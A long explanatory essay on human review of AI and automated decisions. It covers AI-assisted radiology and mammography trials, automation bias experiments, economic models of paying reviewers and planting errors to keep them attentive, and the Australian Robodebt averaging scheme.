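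In a 2023 working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues tested how well experts combine an AI model's predictions with their own judgment. They had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past cases, sometimes with the model's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The model, from an earlier generation of image-reading software, was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

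Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI's prediction was confident and fell when it was uncertain, and they took longer to decide. The researchers traced the lack of overall improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence although it was based on the same image.

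Suppose, for example, that one in ten patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, so the probability rises to 50 percent. The AI then predicts pneumonia too. If its prediction is based only on the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new, and the probability is still 50 percent. But if she treats the prediction as separate evidence of the same strength, she will raise her estimate to 90 percent.

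*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when AI advice does more harm than good to someone who double counts the information they share with the AI. The benefit of advice is the value of the new information it gives the person, minus the loss from using the advice badly. If the AI and the person rely mostly on different information, even imperfect advice helps. With more overlap, weak AI adds too little to make up for the double counting, so the person does better alone until the AI improves. If the overlap is very large, advice never helps, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

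In the model, the AI should eventually decide alone, whatever the size of the overlap, if it keeps improving and people never learn to use it better. The second condition may not hold, because training or a better screen might reduce the double counting. The model also assumes that the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of information as it improves.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. A claims office could apply this to selective review by hiding the software's recommendation from the reviewer. Each case would cost more to review because the reviewer would have to decide it from scratch.

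### What people can still add

The same experiment also provides good evidence for keeping people involved. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. A person can improve a decision if she has relevant information that the software lacks. This advantage may not last, because a hospital can give the next version of the software that history too. It lasts longer when the information is hard to put into a file, such as how a caller sounds on the phone.

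Some evidence from real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse and neglect use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 study of the records by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had other information about the family and the call, which probably made some of the wrong scores look implausible.

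Some people are also much better at overriding than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. A court that looked only at the average across all judges might remove the override for everyone and lose the good decisions of that 10 percent. A court that tracked how each judge's overrides turned out could do better, though it would again see no outcomes for the people it jailed.

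People who defend human review often argue that people handle unusual cases better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the hopes people attach to oversight and describes the evidence on oversight as mixed. A person may be able to reason about a situation absent from the software's training data, but a case that is rare in the data may also be new to the reviewer. In the eye-disease experiment by Raghu and colleagues, doctors had the advantage on a small share of images, but some of those may not have looked unusual to anyone.

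Either the reviewers or the software still has to decide which cases a person takes. The participants who identified birds could choose when to follow the AI, and their 90 percent score shows that they often chose well. The same freedom lowered accuracy on hotel reviews. It therefore makes sense to let reviewers pick their own cases if they are better at the task than the software, and otherwise to let the software pick.

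Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software produces a set of possible answers, designed to include the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, that becomes the decision, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who could choose only from the set made more accurate decisions than people who could choose any answer. The restriction prevents bad overrides, but it also prevents the reviewer from correcting the software when the right answer is missing from the set.

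Sterz and colleagues argue that reviewers reduce risk only if they can change the outcome, understand the situation, control their own actions, and intend to do the job they were given. The managers in the hiring study could change the outcome. If some of them used that power to hire people they liked, more information or a clearer screen would not have helped.

### The Swedish test of partial removal

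The best test of removing some human review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that the second reading finds only 0.44 more cancers for every 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. Breast radiologists are also scarce.

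In a trial called MASAI, researchers used AI to decide which women's mammograms should get a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9. Two read those scored 10, because in earlier studies of past scans the top tenth had contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that screening found.

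The software also helped the radiologists look for cancer. It showed them the risk score of every examination. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then saw the software's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1 percent for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. The main outcome took longer because the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported those results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*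 gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of these and interval cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
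| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. Almost all the additional women they recalled had cancer, since there were 772 false alarms with AI support and 765 without it.

The 12 percent reduction in interval cancers, which Lund University presents as a benefit, is a difference of 11 cancers and could easily be chance. The trial's statistical range runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, and the trial narrowly ruled out a larger one. It therefore supports the claim that screening with AI support does not miss many more of these cancers than double reading, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces the number missed.

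Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the additional ones were probably cancers that standard screening would have found at a later round or that would never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer a round earlier is valuable, but treating a harmless one only hurts the patient. Lång and colleagues named overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless cancers, as a possible side effect to study. Of the 23 additional cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, about half were high-grade and therefore more likely to become dangerous.

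MASAI dropped some second readings and also gave radiologists risk scores and marks, so it cannot show what would happen if a hospital only dropped second readings. The scores and marks may have helped the remaining radiologist find cancers that a second one would otherwise have caught. A claims office that divided its cases the same way but didn't give its reviewers similar help might not get the same result.

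At least one radiologist also looked at every scan. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years of breast imaging experience, and only they could read scans that would get a single reading. The trial is therefore evidence for removing a second reviewer from low-risk cases. Gommers said that the study does not support replacing medical staff with AI, in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The researchers used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and they had not finished analyzing the costs. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method anyway.

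MASAI largely avoids the selective-labels problem that limits the bail study. Women whom the radiologists cleared remain in the health system, so if one develops symptoms, a later diagnosis reveals the missed cancer, whereas banks have no such follow-up for the people they refuse.

### Scans that nobody reads

A Spanish trial went further and let the software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist looking at them. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it did this for about two-thirds of examinations. According to the trial's abstract, reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls for follow-up examinations rose by 14.8 percent, more than the trial's design allowed. These examinations would take up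 some of the time radiologists saved on reading.

The increase depended on the type of image. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a three-dimensional picture, both stayed about the same while the workload fell by a similar amount. Detection and recall rates don't show whether it was safe to leave the low-risk scans unread. If one of those scans contains a cancer, it won't be found until the woman returns with symptoms or has her next screening, so interval cancers are again the outcome that matters most.

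Other programmes keep one radiologist and use software differently. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study of Scottish screening, summarises two of them. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist and an AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 percent fewer recalls. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading cut the reading workload by 33.5 percent and recalls by 20.5 percent, while finding about one more cancer per 1,000 women. Recalls rose in Spain but fell in Denmark, so a hospital can't predict its own results from the software's accuracy alone. A much larger British trial, with 700,000 women across 30 screening sites, is now testing software as the second reader, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

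## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

The calculations for the hypothetical claims office held the reviewers' catch rate at 60 percent. In practice, the catch rate depends on how carefully reviewers check, and people tend to check less carefully when a system rarely errs. If the software's error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, or one decision in 500, a reviewer can work for days without finding a mistake.

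Psychologists explain the drop in checking as a failure of attention or judgment. The reviewer wants to catch errors, but she overlooks them or trusts the system more than she should. Economists explain it as a choice. Checking takes effort, and a reviewer on a fixed wage gains little from effort that almost never changes a decision. Both explanations predict that people will check better systems less, so we can't tell from the drop alone which is right. The difference matters because a warning may help a reviewer who overlooks errors but will do little for one who has no reason to look.

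### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a claims handler overlooks a forged invoice that the software passed. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, as when the handler refuses a valid claim because the software marked it as fraud.

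Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

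Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but whether it was worth having would depend on how serious each error was.

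The students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. But those who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today (2000) lists several explanations the researchers considered, including that people choose whatever takes the least mental effort, work less hard when they share a task, and defer to a computer as they would to an authority.

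Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. The same pilots later said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there.

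### Rare targets are easy to miss

People also overlook rare things when no computer is advising them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects, much as airport screeners search X-ray images of bags. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Volunteers who rarely found a tool stopped searching each image sooner.

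This suggests that better software in a claims office can lower the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, even if they never see a recommendation. But the volunteers knew what the object they were looking for looked like, and a wrong insurance decision may be harder to recognise, so the percentages will not apply to claims offices.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not fix it. Parasuraman and Manzey also described people who followed a recommendation even after looking at the evidence against it. Laziness can't explain this error, because these people had made the effort to check. They may have looked at the evidence without taking it in,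 or noticed the conflict and dismissed it.

### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion in front of them

The largest effects come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the design and results.

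| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table doesn't show how many ratings were wrong because of the suggestions, since it doesn't include unaided readings of the same scans by the same radiologists. The correct suggestions probably account for some of the 79.7 percent.

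A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, made that comparison. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study had only a few readers at each level, so it is weak evidence that experience protects people completely, and experienced radiologists in the mammography study also showed automation bias.

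Experiments with language models have found similar results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent and the others about 85 percent, although all had taken a course on using AI. *Augmentation or erosion* warns that language models may make automation bias worse because they write fluently and sound confident, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

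Researchers can also overcount automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counts a response as biased whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### When is it a mistake not to check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to much of this research in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They argued that an operator monitors too little only if she checks less often than the best rate, which researchers had rarely worked out. Suppose the best use of an operator's time is to look at a gauge once a minute, and a fault shows for only ten seconds. She will miss about five faults in six while doing her job perfectly, so a missed fault does not prove that she was complacent.

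The objection changes how we should read the mammography results. If the rates in the table held across the 40-scan set that included wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 percent of the scans correctly, and very experienced ones about 71 percent. Copying every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by following the AI more. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, their median rating was 9 out of 10 for the AI's accuracy and 2 out of 10 for their own skill. Given those beliefs, it was sensible for them to defer to the AI.

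The low-prevalence effect may also be partly rational. If one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, and a false alarm is as bad as a miss, a screener should stop a bag only when what she sees is at least 99 times as likely in a bag with a weapon as in one without. She will then miss some weapons she would have caught if weapons were common. In real airports a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so requiring such strong evidence before stopping a bag would be a serious mistake.

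The flight experiment is harder to explain as a sensible use of attention. Students with the aid could have used the attention they saved to follow the target, but they tracked it no better than students without the aid, and they reported making as much effort. Students without the aid noticed almost every event, so the job was manageable. But the students were earning course credit and had no stake in the result, so they may not have cared enough to look.

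If not checking is a choice, higher stakes should make people check more. The evidence is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In a later experiment, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy or overall performance (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000).

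People who make less effort may still trust the machine too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Making less effort in those cases is reasonable if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Since these people already trust the AI too little, urging them to be more sceptical could make their decisions worse.

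*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically how reducing human effort as AI improves, a sensible response, can become harmful. In the model, a worker has limited capacity and decides how much effort to put into each project. If she judges the AI accurately, she spends less effort on each project as it improves, completes more projects, and achieves more in total. If she overestimates the AI, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range a better AI lowers the total. If she underestimates it, the total still rises, but more slowly.

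Both explanations therefore have some support. Economics explains well why people check less when they are busy, unskilled or using a system whose answers are presented with high confidence, but not why people falsely remember warning signs or follow the machine even after inspecting contrary evidence. Moray and Inagaki's standard also leaves open whose interests should determine the best rate of checking. A reviewer who skips a file may be making the right choice for herself while leaving her employer and the applicant worse off.

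### Why better software makes diligence more expensive

An employer can try to close that gap by paying reviewers for good work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) argue that this becomes harder as AI improves, and call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. If the software is almost always right, a reviewer who does nothing will look almost as accurate as one who works hard, so the employer has to offer a large reward for a small difference. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, even when careful human review would give the best results, a firm might limit or delay its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

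Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version of the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. More effort raises her catch rate but is a greater burden on her. Her employer can't observe her effort and pays her according to whether the finished decisions are correct. Her pay can never be negative.

Suppose the catch rate equals *e*, effort costs the reviewer $5*e*² a case, and the employer wants a catch rate of 0.6. That much effort costs her $1.80. The employer pays a reward *R* for each correct decision. Since effort matters only when the software is wrong, which happens with probability *p*, her expected payoff is

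*R*(1 − *p* + *p·e*) − 5*e*².

More effort raises her expected reward at the rate *p·R* and her cost at the rate 10*e*. She stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, so the employer must set *R* at 10 × 0.6/*p*, or $6/*p*. The last column of the table assumes that each uncaught error costs $400, as in the claims office.

| Software's error rate | Reward per correct decision | Expected pay per case | Loss prevented per case |
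|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 | $117.60 | $12.00 |
| 2% | $300 | $297.60 | $4.80 |
| 0.2% | $3,000 | $2,997.60 | $0.48 |

The reviewer earns most of this money for the software's work. At a 5 percent error rate, 95 percent of the decisions are already right, so she would earn an average of $114 a case by approving everything unread. Checking the decisions adds only $3.60 a case to her expected pay.

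Yin and colleagues proved that if a reviewer cares only about her average income and is paid in proportion to her number of correct decisions, the expected pay needed to keep her checking is at least a constant divided by *p*, the software's error rate. For more complicated schemes, such as bonuses for reaching an accuracy target, they proved that the minimum for the same reviewer grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*. This bound rises much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent, 1/*p* grows 25-fold while its logarithm roughly doubles. But the bound still has no upper limit as the software approaches perfection.

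The general proof requires one pay schedule to work at every error rate, so an employer who can redesign the schedule as the software improves could avoid its conclusion, at least in theory. In the same example, at a 0.2 percent error rate, the employer could pay about $4,470 for each batch of 500 files with no errors. This would give the reviewer the right incentive at an average cost of about $6 a file. But she would lose the bonus on about a third of batches while working exactly as hard as asked, and the employer would have to recheck all 500 files to know whether it owed her the money.

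The rule against negative pay matters even more. At the 5 percent error rate, a base wage of $4.20 a case would be enough if the employer could fine the reviewer $120 for each error she let through. She would pay an average of $2.40 a case in fines and keep $1.80, which just covers the cost of her effort. At 0.2 percent, the base wage would stay the same but the fine would be $3,000. Few employees could pay such fines or would take a job that carried them.

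Reviewers also have motives the model leaves out, such as professional pride, concern for the people affected and fear of losing their jobs. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial kept finding cancers even though fewer than 1 percent of the women had one. The paradox is best understood as a warning about relying on pay to keep reviewers accurate, since nobody has shown that reviewers always stop checking carefully when errors become rare.

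### When passable work becomes cheap

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a related conclusion through a different argument. It assumes that employers cannot pay workers less than nothing, and that AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only somewhat easier. Careful work therefore takes more extra effort, compared with adequate work, than it did before.

Suppose an employee's daily output is worth $250 if it is good and nothing if it isn't. Careful work always produces good output and costs her $30 in effort. Careless work costs her $20 and produces good output four times in five. Her employer pays only for good output, so carelessness saves her $10 in effort but loses her a fifth of her pay on average. She will therefore be careful only if she is paid at least $50. The employer pays her $50 because that leaves it $200, whereas accepting careless work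 for an average of $20 would leave it $180 on average.

AI lowers the cost of careful work to $24 and of careless work to $8. Because the difference is $16, the employer must pay $80 for careful work, which leaves it $170. Careless work leaves it $192, so the employer accepts careless work and earns $8 less than before the AI arrived. The employee loses the $20 she used to earn beyond the cost of her effort.

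Both the employer and the employee would prefer to go back to the old contract, but under it the employee has a reason to use the AI secretly, because careless work has become so easy. Fahn and colleagues show that workers who can adopt AI on their own will do so even where this leaves both sides worse off. In a review office, the result could be a low-paid job approving decisions that nobody is paid to examine.

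### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for catching errors that the employer has planted. The employer knows the right answers to these cases, so it can easily check the reviewers' work. Their chance of earning a bonus then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however accurate the software becomes.

In the example above, suppose the employer plants errors in 5 percent of cases and pays $120 for each one she corrects. More effort raises her expected bonus at a rate of 0.05 × $120, or $6, which again equals 10*e* when *e* is 0.6. She collects the bonus in 3 percent of cases, so the scheme costs an average of $3.60 a case whether the software errs in 5 percent of cases or 0.2 percent. Because she can't tell which errors are planted, she looks just as hard for real ones.

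An employer that records the software's recommendations could get the same result by paying reviewers for each real error they correct. At an error rate of 5 percent, a $120 bonus for each correction would also cost $3.60 a case. But at 0.2 percent the bonus would have to be $3,000, and a reviewer would wait a long time between payments. The employer would also have to confirm that each correction was right. Planted errors allow smaller, more frequent bonuses and avoid most disputes.

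Planting errors can keep a reviewer checking a very reliable system, but the employer may be better off without the review. If an uncaught error costs $400 and the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, bonuses of $3.60 per case break even at an error rate of 1.5 percent, before counting wages and delay. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, the bonuses still cost $3.60 per case, but the reviewer prevents only 48 cents of loss.

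Planting errors fails if reviewers can recognise the planted cases before making an effort, because they will then check only those. Partial recognition weakens the method. If a reviewer thinks an ordinary-looking file has a 4 percent rather than a 5 percent chance of containing a planted error, her effort on that file drops from 0.6 to 0.48. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real software mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but an accurate system makes few of them. Invented errors are easier to produce, though reviewers may learn to spot them. A planted numerical error may also be so small that a careful reviewer reasonably accepts it, or so large that anyone would notice.

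Each planted error takes work to prepare, and the office has to remove any missed ones before they reach a customer. Reviewers may also learn to look for familiar mistakes and overlook a new one. If they become quicker to suspect errors, they may override correct decisions more often, which can easily cancel the benefit.

The evidence for the scheme comes from simulations. Using data from an American opinion survey, Yin and colleagues estimate that it would cut the cost of labelling data to a given precision by about 80 percent compared with other methods. Their simulated workers respond to pay as the model assumes, and even in a test where they respond more weakly, their basic behaviour is the same. Real reviewers might resent being tested or not do the arithmetic.

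Planted errors might help with failures of attention too. In a 2007 follow-up study, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they got feedback on each answer. Airports already add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which tests screeners and gives them more practice at finding weapons.

### Giving a person the final say

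An employer can also change who makes the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines how this affects the employee's effort. In its model, an employee can put effort into investigating which option is best, and an AI finds the employer's preferred option with a known probability. The employee has her own favourite option, which the employer likes somewhat less. If neither the AI nor the employee finds an option, none is chosen.

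When the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only if the AI fails. She works at least as hard when she has the final say, because her work then also lets her choose her favourite option when the AI would have picked another. In both cases, she works less as the AI improves, because she can rely on it more.

Suppose the employer values its preferred option at $100 and the employee's favourite at $95. The employee gets half as much benefit from the employer's preferred option as from her own. Without an AI, she works hard enough to find her favourite 80 percent of the time, so the employer expects $76. If her cost of effort rises with the square of the probability that she succeeds, the model gives the following results.

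| AI finds the employer's preferred option | Employer's gain if the employee decides | Employer's gain if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | $74.00 | $68.64 |
| 40% | $75.20 | $67.36 |
| 60% | $79.60 | $72.16 |
| 80% | $87.20 | $83.04 |
| 95% | $95.00 | $95.19 |
| Always | $98.00 | $100.00 |

An AI that succeeds 40 percent of the time leaves the employer worse off than having no AI, whether the employee or the AI has the final say, because the employee does less useful work and the AI doesn't make up the difference. At 60 percent, the employer benefits from the AI if the employee keeps the final say, but is still worse off if the AI decides. The employer should give the AI the final say only when it is almost perfect.

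An employer may therefore prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best one available. In the table, an employer that has given the AI the final say would do better with an AI that succeeds 20 percent of the time than with one that succeeds 40 percent of the time. Athey and colleagues call this "unreliable AI". They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends options that the employee particularly dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid accepting one. These strategies help the employer only when the employee's effort responds strongly to how good the AI is, and an employer with a nearly perfect AI has no reason to use either.

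The result also depends on the employee wanting nearly the same thing as the employer. If the employer valued her favourite option at only $50, it should give the decision to any AI that succeeds at least half the time. Authority gives people a reason to work, but it also lets them follow their own preferences. Many of the managers who overruled hiring tests apparently made worse choices by doing so.

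An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua offers some support for the claim that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the management scholar Ethan Mollick's description of the experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none, and Mollick says they became lazy and careless. Athey and colleagues would predict this result if the better AI reduced the recruiters' effort, but trusting the AI too much would have produced the same result.

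Deliberately using a worse system is harder to defend when other people suffer from its mistakes. A hospital that chose a less accurate cancer detector to keep its radiologists alert would harm some patients whenever the radiologists failed to compensate for its lower accuracy. The hospital could instead use the more accurate detector and hide its suggestions on a sample of scans, or withhold each suggestion until the radiologist had recorded her own opinion.

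### Choosing a remedy

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason people stopped checking. Skitka tested several remedies in a second flight experiment with 144 students. Students who monitored the instruments in pairs made no fewer errors than those who worked alone. Displaying the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions did not reduce errors, and neither did telling students that they must verify instructions. A fuller explanation of omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced the average number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events the aid did not announce.

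This difference makes sense if the training reminded students to check an instruction when they saw one. With an unannounced event, there was nothing on the screen to trigger the reminder. A claims office might therefore be able to train staff to question a suspicious refusal but still struggle to get them to notice problems in files the software had passed.

According to Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch suggests showing radiologists how probable each AI result is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable. His suggestions fit the view that people misjudge the system. In Qi and Wang's model, accurate information about the error rate would also help if workers overestimate the system. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, and better information can't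 motivate a reviewer who already knows that checking isn't worth her time.

The employer has to change what that reviewer gains or loses. It can pay her for catching planted errors, give her authority over cases where her interests match its own, or stop setting quotas that punish her for reading carefully. Knowledge at Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where their effort will matter.

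Selective review can help with both causes. In the claims office, the riskiest tenth of files has an error rate of 14 percent, compared with 2 percent overall. Reviewers who see only those files find errors more often, which should help them stay attentive. Selective review also lowers the reward needed for each correct decision in the pay example, from $300 to about $43. Agarwal and colleagues arrive at a similar arrangement from their experimental data, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the uncertain ones. They found that showing people the AI's predictions on the uncertain cases would add almost no benefit.

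An office that doesn't know why its reviewers miss errors could find out by planting errors and varying the bonus for catching them. If reviewers catch more when the bonus is higher, they could find the errors but had too little reason to look. If a much higher bonus makes no difference, the office should examine the screen design, the workload and the reviewers' training, or ask whether a person can detect those errors at all.

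## What happened when welfare agencies and insurers cut case-by-case judgment?

Welfare agencies and health insurers decide huge numbers of small cases, so they save a lot of money by reducing the time staff spend on each one. In Australia and Michigan, benefit agencies let software decide that people owed money or had committed fraud. Dutch tax officials still looked at files, but demanded full repayment for small mistakes. In the United States, patients are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, for allegedly letting software decide which care to refuse. Inquiries and audits have established the main facts in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, but no court has yet decided whether the allegations against the insurers are true.

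### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings themselves, and the tax office has a separate record of what they earned over the whole year. If the two don't match, the agency may have overpaid. Officers used to check such cases by hand, reviewing about 20,000 files a year, according to the official inquiry's account quoted by the legal blogger barnoldlaw (2023) in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

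The Australian scheme known as Robodebt replaced most of this work with an averaging calculation. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under various names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Software spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Recipients who could not show that the average was wrong received a debt. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the law magazine LSJ reports. Officers had previously reviewed about that many cases in a year.

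Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A student receives it for the first half of the tax year, when she earns nothing, then leaves it for a job that pays her A$26,000 by the end of the year. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she received the benefit. On that income she would have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, even though she owes nothing.

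Someone who stays on the benefit all year can also get a false debt if her shifts are irregular. If she earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, she is entitled to A$500 over the four weeks, but is allowed only A$200 when her earnings are averaged. An expert who studied the method for the inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that it assumes stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

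Officials knew early on that Robodebt might be illegal. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the possible need for this change. The royal commission later found that the proposal sent to Cabinet was misleading.

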